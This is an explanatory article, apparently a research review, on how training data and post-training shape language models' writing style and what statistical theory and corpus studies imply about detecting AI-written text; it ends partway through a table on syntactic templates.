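# How training data shapes the writing style of language models, and what that means for detecting AI-written text

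## How a language model acquires a style and what a detector looks for

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and most other chatbots run on such models. Developers first train the models on an enormous collection of text, much of it written by people, and then train them further on chosen examples and on judgements of answers. Many readers say they can recognise the models' writing by features such as certain recurring words or frequent bulleted lists. Some teachers, publishers and employers use software meant to detect it. How much they can conclude from the software's results depends on where the style came from.

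### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are produced by a program called a tokenizer. Common words stay whole, rarer ones are split into fragments, and punctuation marks usually get tokens of their own. Developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the larger models have a list of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has 64,256, so it needs more tokens to represent the same page. Given any stretch of text, the model computes how likely each token on its list is to come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

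Training compares the probabilities with real text. The model receives the start of a passage, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Confident mistakes therefore produce large penalties. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

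Suppose that in a corpus, or body of text, "The results" is followed by "show" 60% of the time, "suggest" 30% and "underscore" 10%. A model that gave "show" a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each would have a small loss when the next word was "show" and a large one otherwise, averaging about 2.7 bits. A model that matched the corpus's probabilities would average about 1.3 bits, the lowest average possible. A well-trained model therefore ends up at roughly 60, 30 and 10, and writes "underscore" about as often as the corpus does. Some detectors use perplexity, which is calculated from the same kind of average and is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. An average of 1.3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which is much like guessing among two and a half equally likely words.

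*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as producing a model whose distribution of text approximates the distribution its training documents came from. The paper adds that generating text word by word matters less than it seems to, because the probabilities a model assigns to whole documents also determine the probability of every continuation.

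The odds also depend on the prompt. Suppose half of the invented corpus is scientific abstracts, which split 35% "show", 50% "suggest" and 15% "underscore". The other half is news reports, which split 85%, 10% and 5%. The average is still 60%, 30% and 10%, but neither kind of document follows it. A good predictor uses the abstract odds when it is given the opening of an abstract.

Linguists call these kinds of writing registers. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, define them as "situationally characterized text varieties" and counted the tokens in each across a large English web corpus. Wikis and information sites supplied about 695 billion tokens, news and blogs 545 billion, advertising and commercial sites 421 billion, opinion 416 billion, discussion forums 314 billion, interviews and speeches 32 billion, and lyrics and poems 20 billion. Some documents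 carry more than one label. The human writing a model learns from is this uneven mixture, with a lot of sales copy and very little speech.

### What goes into pretraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model only predicts tokens. Few developers fully disclose where their training text came from, who wrote or rated it, and when. The Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Ordinary web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Most of the rest is mathematics, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 0.04%.

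To make that mix, the team filtered and deduplicated 252.6 billion crawled documents, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and those with high scores could appear in the mix up to seven times. Its training examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations. So even where people wrote every page, this scoring probably tilted the mix a little towards pages that explain things the way an assistant does.

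People no longer write all the text that models train on. The K2 team's own pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning tokens that other models wrote, for a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion. They include 1.1 billion documents that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote, ranging from legal memoranda and lesson plans to project timelines. Other developers also train on synthetic text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists web pages, books, scientific papers and news, as well as web pages that software has augmented and tasks it has generated from scratch. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for Claude Opus 5, reports more than ten trillion text tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed datasets, printed texts, chats from users who allowed it, and synthetic text, but the summary does not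 give the share of each.

Synthetic text contains the stylistic habits of the model that wrote it. When GPT-OSS wrote programming tasks for K2-Horizon, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team removed the phrase before training. It also built a compression program to measure repetition across the synthetic documents, because people can miss a pattern at that scale and a model may still learn to reproduce it. A slightly overused sentence structure is harder to find and remove than a sign-off.

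Many developers now add a further stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more selective material. Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens and includes instructions with answers and worked reasoning, most of it synthetic. This blurs the term "base model", which means a model that has had only pretraining. Many experiments use base models as examples of raw imitation, but recent ones have often already seen a good deal of assistant-style text.

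### What post-training adds

A base model continues documents. If given a question, it may add four more questions, as a page of exam exercises would. Post-training turns it into an assistant, also called a post-trained, "instruct", "chat" or "aligned" model. Post-training usually begins with more next-token prediction, on prompts paired with example answers. Next comes preference training, in which developers collect two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable. Many developers then let the model attempt tasks and reward the outputs that pass a check, such as whether a sum is correct.

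This training uses little data compared with pretraining. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts with example answers and about 260,000 prompts for preference training. Some of the prompts come from real users. Where an existing dataset had answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the team replaced them with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. For many of the preference pairs, the team labelled an answer from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as better than one from a Qwen3 model about one-fiftieth its size, without comparing the two answers. A GPT model judged other pairs. People still do some of this work elsewhere, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who contribute through "preference selection".

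A chatbot's style may come from the preferences of paid raters, or from an older chatbot whose answers were used as training examples. Some of that style is unintended. Ettinger and colleagues observed that preference data often lead models to write overly long answers, and they added steps to counter this.

If raters favoured answers that contain "underscore", the probability of that word after "The results" might rise from 10%, as in the invented corpus, to 30%. The assistant would then use it there three times as often as the people in the corpus. One instance is weak evidence, since people write it too, but many such small excesses over a long text can together give a detector substantial evidence.

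Post-training appears to narrow a model's range of styles. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the target of post-training as polished, structured text that raters like, which is a much narrower range than the web contains. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model that performed best overall against a human corpus was a base model. But models pick up some habits earlier, in pretraining. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) examined sequences of parts of speech that recur across many texts, such as the pattern that "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" shares with many other phrases from reviews. Of the recurring patterns in model text, 76% also appeared in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human-written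 text. The Olmo model in the study had learned the patterns by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, and later training did not overwrite them. A model can evidently learn a construction from human writing in pretraining and still use it more often than people do.

### Style, authorship and trust

Style here means measurable habits of wording, grammar, punctuation and layout, as distinct from content. A style-based detector is software that classifies a text as human-written or AI-written from the text alone. It computes a score, for instance from the text's perplexity or its similarity to labelled examples, and labels the text AI-written if the score is above a chosen cutoff.

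Disputes about AI writing often confuse three questions: whether a text reads like a chatbot's, whether a machine produced it, and whether a reader can trust its content. The answers can easily differ. Myntti and colleagues' web corpus holds about 306 billion tokens that their classifier labelled as machine translation. If the labels are right, machines produced that text, but it need not sound like ChatGPT. When the *K2-Horizon* team removed "Good luck!" from its programming tasks, the most obvious sign of their origin disappeared, but the origin stayed the same. A person can also write like a chatbot unaided, because they admire the style or learned formal English from the sort of prose that raters reward. Authorship is also a matter of degree, since many people now draft a text themselves and have a model tidy it.

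Identifying a text as machine-written does not show whether it is accurate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday in day-month form, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all in the right format but wrong, because the birthday is in autumn. Their analysis shows that such errors would occur even with error-free training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because arbitrary dates follow no pattern it could learn. Spelling and idiom do follow patterns, so the prose is fluent whether or not the date is right.

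### Two ways to be wrong

A detector can accuse a person or miss a machine. The table shows invented results for 100 texts of each kind.

| | Detector says "AI" | Detector says "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written texts | 2 | 98 |
| 100 AI-written texts | 90 | 10 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels AI-written, here 2%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it wrongly labels human-written, here 10%. A stricter cutoff for the label "AI" produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

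A teacher or an editor usually wants to know the chance that a particular accused writer is innocent, and neither rate gives it. That chance also depends on what share of the texts checked are AI-written. In the table, people wrote 2 of the 92 flagged texts. If the same detector checks 1,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote only 50, it flags 45 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 written by people, so people wrote about 30% of the flagged essays.

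Error rates also depend on the texts used to measure them. A false positive rate measured on news articles may not hold for song lyrics or for essays by people writing in a second language, and a false negative rate measured on text from one company's chatbot may not hold for a base model.

Language models learn their style from people, directly in pretraining and indirectly in later training, which limits what style can prove about authorship. If a model imitated its corpus perfectly, a detector would have nothing to find. Detectors must therefore look for departures from human habits. These departures come from particular training choices, so another developer's models may not share them, and human writers may copy them.

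## What theory says about detecting text that imitates human writing

Pretraining tends to remove the differences that detectors rely on. Two papers from 2023 drew seemingly opposite conclusions from this. One offered a proof that detection must fail as language models improve, and the other offered a proof that detection is almost always possible. The main inequality in each paper is correct. The papers differ in how much text they assume the detector has, and both rely on assumptions about writers and models that are only partly true.

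### Why pretraining pulls a model towards its corpus

In the previous section's example, a model that matched its invented corpus had an average loss of 1.3 bits, and an overconfident one had 2.7. The excess of about 1.4 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the corpus and the second model. In general:

average loss = entropy of the corpus + KL divergence

A language model's training loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the KL divergence between the corpus and the model. The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot change, so every reduction in loss is an equal reduction in KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over text from the corpus, of the logarithm of the ratio of the corpus's probability to the model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*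 (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves the same identity for whole documents. Training on one token at a time therefore pulls the model towards the corpus's distribution of complete texts.

A model with a low loss might still differ from its training corpus in ways that show up only over longer stretches of text. Cao and Vempala rule this out, under certain conditions, by showing how a detector can be used to improve the model. Suppose some test on windows of k tokens flags the model's text more often than the corpus's, by a margin α. Making the model less likely to write what the test flags then lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. So if a slightly larger model cannot lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. For a window of 100 tokens and a margin of 10 percentage points, this minimum reduction is 0.000025 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

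The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size of network, and it covers only tests that a network of limited size can carry out. It is good evidence that pretraining moves a model toward human writing, but much weaker evidence about how close any real model gets.

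### The ceiling on any detector

Write H(x) for the probability that the human source produces a text x, and M(x) for the probability that the machine does. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts:

TV = the largest value of M(A) − H(A) over all sets of texts A = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

Suppose an assistant follows "The results" with "show" 50% of the time, "suggest" 20% and "underscore" 30%, while the people in the invented corpus use those words 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The differences are 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.2. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gets the same number from the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probabilities for each word. Here the overlap is 50% + 20% + 10% = 80%, and TV is the remaining 20%.

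However complicated a detector is, it divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it does not. Call the flagged set A. The true positive rate, meaning the share of machine texts that the detector flags, is M(A). The false positive rate is H(A). No set has a gap between them larger than TV, so:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The best detector in the example flags "underscore". It catches 30% of the machine's sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones, a difference of 20 percentage points, which is the maximum the TV allows. Under the same limit, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Schnell shows that with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, here 40%. An error of zero requires a TV of 1, meaning that no text could come from both sources.

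Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, first released in 2023, turned this inequality into a limit on a common summary of detector performance. As the cutoff of a detector becomes more lenient, its true and false positive rates rise together. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic"). It equals the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the curve can never lie more than TV above the diagonal line for guessing, or above 1, adding up the area gives:

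AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

A TV of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a TV of 0.9 allows at most 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. Even the best detector often stays below this limit. For the three words above, it reaches about 0.62, because reaching 0.68 would require some texts that only the machine writes and others that only people write.

The 2023 version presented the bound as an impossibility result, in which even the best detector would barely beat guessing if the language model were good enough. The abstract of the later journal version uses the milder phrase "insights into the fundamental challenges" of detection. The milder wording fits the formula better, because the formula does not give a value for TV, and a TV of 0.9 would still allow an excellent detector.

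Pinsker's inequality provides the link back to pretraining. It states that TV is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses it to argue that detection becomes impossible as the KL divergence approaches zero. For the assistant above, the KL divergence from the human distribution is about 0.12 nats, so TV can be at most 0.25. Its actual value is 0.2.

### How small differences add up

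Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the inequality but objected to applying it to one short sample. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. An investigator can collect many of its posts, and the relevant TV is then the one between whole collections.

Suppose that 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences contain some feature, such as a particular construction. For a single sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a detector that flags the feature catches 60% of machine sentences but also flags 50% of human ones. In 100 independent sentences, the expected counts are 50 and 60. Each count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5, so the expected counts are about two standard deviations apart. A detector that flags texts with 55 or more sentences with the feature wrongly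 flags about 18% of human texts and misses about 13% of machine texts. The TV between texts of this length is nearly 0.7. With 400 sentences, the expected counts are 200 and 240, the standard deviation is only about 10, and both error rates fall to roughly 2%.

The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows with the square root of the length. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, for independent samples, the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Detection needs on the order of 1/TV² samples, where TV is the distance for one sample, so a detector may need four times as much text if a model halves its distance from human writing. If the two distributions are identical, the expected counts are the same at any length, and more text doesn't help.

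Their experiments also support this, though one improvement looks too large. On text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If scores follow bell curves, a second passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The team had retrained the classifier on pairs of passages, which may explain some of the extra gain.

A low loss per token does not ensure that a model's long texts are hard to detect. In Cao and Vempala's analysis, the advantage of any test on k consecutive tokens is at most √(k × d/2), where d is the KL divergence per token in nats. If d is 0.01, the advantage is at most 7 percentage points for one token and 32 for 20 tokens. At 200 tokens the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits how well a test can do.

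### Real sentences are not independent

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) treats a single essay as one sample, and the argument about accumulation gives no useful guarantee for one sample when TV is small. Chakraborty and colleagues count each sentence as a sample, so a 500-word essay might hold 25. Even if those samples were independent, the feature above would give expected counts of 12.5 and 15 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and a detector using it alone would be wrong about three times in ten. A detector that combines many features can do better, provided the features do not all carry the same information.

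Sentences in the same paragraph tend to resemble each other, so each adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. If the 100 sentences come in ten paragraphs of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between sentences in a paragraph, a standard correction from survey statistics makes the variance of the count 3.7 times as large. The expected counts still differ by 10, but the standard deviation rises from 5 to almost 10, and the text provides about as much evidence as 27 independent sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues prove in a second theorem that detection remains possible with correlated blocks of text but takes more samples. That result need not hold for every kind of dependence. Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that showing the error approaches zero requires further assumptions. For example, if a writer settles on a formal tone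 in the first line and tone is the only clue, the next fifty lines add no evidence.

Later work replaces the independence assumption with weaker conditions. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) scores each token using a model's probabilities, then subtracts the average score of the tokens the model would choose after the same preceding text. In text that the model wrote, these differences average zero regardless of what came before. A central limit theorem for dependent data then describes how their sum varies, which allows statistical guarantees on the detector's error rates.

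*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) also allows for editing and for many different human writers. In its model, each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and an editor replaces some share of the machine's tokens. For each human writer, there is a largest ratio by which the machine overuses a token relative to that writer. R is the smallest of these ratios across all writers. If the editor replaces at least 1 − 1/R of the tokens, the edited text can exactly match the writer with the smallest ratio, and no detector works at any length. Below that share, a suitable test has error rates that shrink to zero as the text grows, even against the worst editor and for the most machine-like writer.

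For the three-word assistant and a single human source, the most overused word is "underscore", R is 3, and the limit is two-thirds of the text. The limit is this high because the editor in this model cannot choose which words to replace. An editor who could target "underscore" would have to change only two-thirds of its occurrences, which is 20% of the sentences. That 20% equals the TV, because the TV is also the smallest share of one source's texts that someone must change to make them match the other's.

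Lighter editing also raises the amount of text a detector needs. According to *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the evidence depends on the square of the share that remains machine-like, so a detector needs about four times the length if half of a machine text is human-like. Li and colleagues partly remedied this by limiting how far any single token can move the score towards "human". When they replaced 20% of each machine text with human writing at random positions, the limit raised the Binoculars detector's detection rate by 27 percentage points, at a target false positive rate of 5%.

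### Which people, and which texts

The formulas for TV contain a single distribution H for human text. As Schnell argues, no such distribution exists, because a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam hardly write from one stable source. Consistent with this, *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that human-written texts lay further apart from each other in a numerical representation (0.47) than machine-written ones did (0.30). A classifier trained on only some kinds of human writing can easily misjudge the rest.

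Garland applies the basic inequality to a university. If a student's writing is within a distance δ of the machine's, a detector that catches a share β of machine texts must wrongly flag that student with a probability of at least β − δ. If 10% of students are within 0.05 of the machine and the detector catches 80% of machine texts, the average false positive rate across all students is at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%. Under the stricter requirement that no student face a false positive risk above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts if even one student is within 0.05 of the machine.

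Garland stresses that these figures are illustrations, and they depend mostly on the assumed 10%. A distance of 0.05 is so small that even the best possible detector, given one text, would be wrong 47.5% of the time when choosing between that student and the machine. Nobody has measured how many students write like that, but the inequality can be used with a detector's measured error rates to limit the number. If a detector catches 80% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of all students' texts, at most 1.3% of the students can be that close. The diversity of writers therefore guarantees a problem only where some of them overlap with the machine.

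Machine text poses a similar difficulty, because a user rarely knows which model to suspect. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats it as a mixture of many models' distributions. People also ask chatbots for only a narrow range of registers. If half of a human test set were song lyrics and all the machine texts were essays, TV would be at least 0.5 from genre alone. A detector could do well on such a test and still be useless to a teacher, who needs to tell human essays from machine essays.

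The KL argument is also limited because the loss is an average over the corpus. If essays make up 1% of the training text, an extra 0.5 nats per token on essays raises the average loss by only 0.005 nats. A model can therefore match its corpus closely on average and still write recognisably odd essays.

### When imitation is no longer the aim

Even a perfect base model can produce detectable text if people change its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into about 78%, 20% and 2%. In this example, the change in temperature alone puts the output at a TV of 0.18 from the corpus.

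Some detectors test for this kind of excess predictability. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the score of the detector Fast-DetectGPT is on average at least as high for the model's own text as for human text. At ordinary temperatures the claim is based on observation, and they note that such scores become less reliable at high temperatures.

Post-training is a more serious problem for the argument that detection must fail. *Uncertainty in Authorship* calls convergence with human text "the intended goal of LLM training" and concludes that detection works only until models get close enough. That describes pretraining fairly well, but preference training optimises for what raters like. A model that learns to overuse "underscore" because raters favour it has improved by its developers' measure, but its loss on human text has gone up. The KL argument gives no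 reason to expect this overuse to be corrected unless the developers add a penalty for straying from the base model, and even then the best trade-off usually differs from the base model. Experiments on base and post-trained models are needed to measure how large the difference is.

The bound of Sadasivan et al. applies to every model, including post-trained ones, and if TV fell towards zero, detection from the text alone would become guesswork. But a model can become better at mathematics, or more pleasant to consult, without writing more like people do. The prediction that detectors will fail as models improve therefore also assumes that developers will keep reducing TV, which no theorem shows. The argument about length guarantees success only with enough text, and a teacher with one short essay cannot get 400 more sentences from the same source.

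Experiments can only give a lower bound on TV. Garland notes that if a classifier correctly labels a fraction a of a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, TV between those two sources must be at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 99% on a large, fair sample shows that TV is at least about 0.98 for that model, those prompts and those writers. An accuracy of 60% shows only that TV is at least 0.2, since the texts may be nearly indistinguishable or the classifier may be poor.

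## Comparing model text with human text and with the training corpus

Linguists compare registers by counting grammatical features in large collections of text. Researchers can use the same counts to find which features a language model uses more often than people do, and by how much. For the few models with public training data, they can also check whether people were already writing that way in the training text.

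### Grammar and vocabulary beside matched human text

A fair comparison needs human and machine texts of the same kind. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) used 12,000 English texts by people, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, film and television scripts, and podcast transcripts. The researchers took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first chunk to six models, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the human author's second chunk. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of them base models. Some models refused or gave unusably short answers, which left 8,290 texts with a continuation from every model.

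The team counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The post-trained models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o put two in one sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The post-trained models also used nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, at about 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. One Llama sentence contains four ("deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption"). GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent, as in "the window was broken", about half as often as people did. This makes the prose dense and noun-heavy, even when the model is continuing a podcast. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones. Llama's base models, however, were much closer than its post-trained ones.

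Some differences in vocabulary are far larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. Such words are unremarkable in a novel, but GPT-4o also used them in registers where people rarely do. Finding "tapestry" in a news report is a real clue that a model wrote it, but the word appeared in only 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, so its absence is hardly evidence of a human author. A single participial clause proves nothing, but the number of them in 500 words can be informative. Very large ratios can also be accidents. The smallest Llama base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times.

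Reinhart and colleagues then trained classifiers on the 66 counts alone. When separating human text from the text of one known model, a classifier was typically right 93% to 98% of the time, even on a second collection of texts it had not been trained on. Those accuracies imply a total variation distance between human and model text of at least 0.86 to 0.96 at this length, a large gap for such simple counts. But accuracy fell sharply on abstracts of scientific papers that GPT-3.5 had written from their titles. Classifiers trained on text from post-trained models still did better than guessing, while those trained on text from Llama's base models scored 50%, no better than chance. Both the register and the model had changed, so either or both could have caused the drop.

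People's style also changes over the course of a text, and comparisons have to allow for that. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which also had models continue human texts, measured this change using Biber's "dimensions", groups of features that tend to rise and fall together. On the dimension that runs from involved, conversational prose to informational prose, the human texts moved 1.5 points towards the informational end between their first and second parts. Someone who compared a model's continuation with its prompt would wrongly attribute that shift to the model.

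Most of the 16 models in the benchmark nevertheless shifted the style of English texts in similar directions. Their prose was more informational than the human authors' and referred to things more explicitly, rather than with words like "here" and "then". They also used less of the style Biber calls "abstract", which he identifies partly by its passives. This is consistent with the low passive count for GPT-4o. The models matched narrative style more easily.

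### What changes from one register to another

A prompt with 500 words of human prose gives the model a style to copy, but most users only describe what they want. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested this more common case with seven post-trained open models. The human texts, all from before the release of ChatGPT, came from five registers: everyday conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news. Each model received only a description of the situation and content, such as a one-sentence summary of a news story, and wrote a text of about 400 tokens.

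The team turned every text into a list of 67 feature counts and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy between the human and machine collections. This measure reflects the whole spread of the counts as well as their averages, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Two random samples of human texts differ a little by chance, so the team used that difference as its baseline. In every register, every model's texts differed from the human texts by more than the baseline.

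All seven models used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people in every register, except for the two Qwen models in fiction. They all used longer words. With a few exceptions, again in fiction, they also used more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. These results agree with those of Reinhart and colleagues, which is good evidence that the habits are not peculiar to GPT-4o or to continuation prompts.

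The models overused some other features in only one register. In conversation, they overused "pied-piping", which puts a preposition before its relative pronoun ("the friend with whom I stayed"). In academic writing they split more infinitives than people did, and in news they more often used a "that" clause as the subject of a sentence. They used more ordinary nouns than people did in conversation, fiction and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing. Their conversations were less involved than real ones, and most of the models wrote more narrative academic prose than academics do. The models seem to write closer to a middle register than people do, though this does not explain why they overuse nominalisations even in academic writing.

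No model was the most human-like in all five registers. A Qwen model came closest in conversation, fiction and news, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B in academic writing and how-to articles. A model's size did not determine its rank. Showing the models up to three human examples usually made their texts only slightly more human-like. The models' texts also varied less than the human ones in every register except conversation. A classifier that Nieth and colleagues trained on all the registers together was less accurate than one trained for a single register, so a detector that ignores register probably loses some accuracy.

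An older chatbot varied its style even less between registers. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared student essays and Wikipedia entries with versions by ChatGPT-3.5, using the frequencies of 27 common words such as "the", "not" and "that". Along the main pattern of variation in these frequencies, human essays differed clearly from human encyclopedia entries, while ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable. With a differently worded prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries did differ, but less than the human ones. The study used only 50 human texts of each kind and a model that is now several generations old. Its result on prompts still matters, because it means that any measurement of a model's style partly reflects the prompt.

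The same habits appear when a model edits a person's work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai et al., 2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When people revised, they typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A text written by a person can therefore take on much of the measured style when a model is asked to tidy it.

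### One AI style or several

Chatbots differ enough in style that a classifier can tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

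To find out where the differences lay, the team altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy among the five chatbots |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Layout marks only | 73.1% |
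| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% |

Most of the signal remained when the words were shuffled, so much of it lies in how often each chatbot uses particular words. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the others. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the chatbot with around 50% accuracy. Headings, bold type and lists also helped identify it, even with all the words hidden.

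The results for paraphrase and translation are more surprising, because GPT-4o mini had rewritten all of the answers in its own wording. The remaining differences were largely in content, such as how much background an answer gave and which points it covered. Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as more detailed and Claude's as more concise. The experiment shows that information about which model wrote the original answer survives rewriting. But the classifier for paraphrased text was trained on paraphrased text, and a detector trained only on original answers might well miss that information.

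The 97.1% figure also comes from a test that used only texts by five known chatbots, so it doesn't show how often such a classifier would mistake human writing for a chatbot's. Classifiers for four smaller open models remained accurate on new collections of prompts, at 88% to 99%. Accuracy was only 59.8% for telling apart four sizes of the same Qwen model, and changing how the software picked tokens from one model's probabilities made almost no detectable difference to the text.

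These results are compatible with the shared habits above. GPT-4o and post-trained Llama 3 both overuse participial clauses, but they depart from human writing in opposite directions on other features. In the counts by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, and Llama used them less. The pattern was reversed for clauses joined with "and" or "but". When one classifier sorted human texts and all six models' texts into seven groups, it was right 66% of the time, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It labelled only 4.2% of the machine texts as human. It attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model, but that mistake was more likely because six of the seven possible answers were models.

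"AI style" is therefore a reasonable name for a few tendencies that most post-trained models share, chiefly dense noun phrases and participial clauses. The phrases readers recognise most easily are often specific to one company's chatbot, or even one version of it. A detector that relies on the word "certainly" could work very well on text from the 2024 version of ChatGPT but poorly on text from its competitors.

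### Repeated phrases and sentence patterns

Models also repeat phrases more than people do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about eight million tokens of machine text with about as many of human text. In the human text, 89% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 69% in the machine text. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, and the people wrote it 870 times. Part of this gap may come from how the texts were collected, since answers to similar prompts naturally share phrases.

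A text can be repetitive without reusing any phrase, so Shaib and colleagues counted recurring sequences of parts of speech, which they call syntactic templates. They looked for templates four to eight words long and kept the 100 most frequent. Of 500 film-review summaries written by the Allen Institute's OLMo model, 103 contained the sequence verb, determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun, as in "creates a unique and intense viewing experience".

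About 95% of the models' film-review summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human texts. The 38% is an average of the shares for human summaries (46.4%) and the reviews they summarised (29.3%). The human summaries are the better comparison because their writers had the same task as the models. Length also affects these shares, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The table compares models with human summaries on three tasks.

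| Task | Human summaries with a template | Model summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words, human | Templates per 100 words, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46.4% | 95% | 4.0 | 4.1 to 15.1 |
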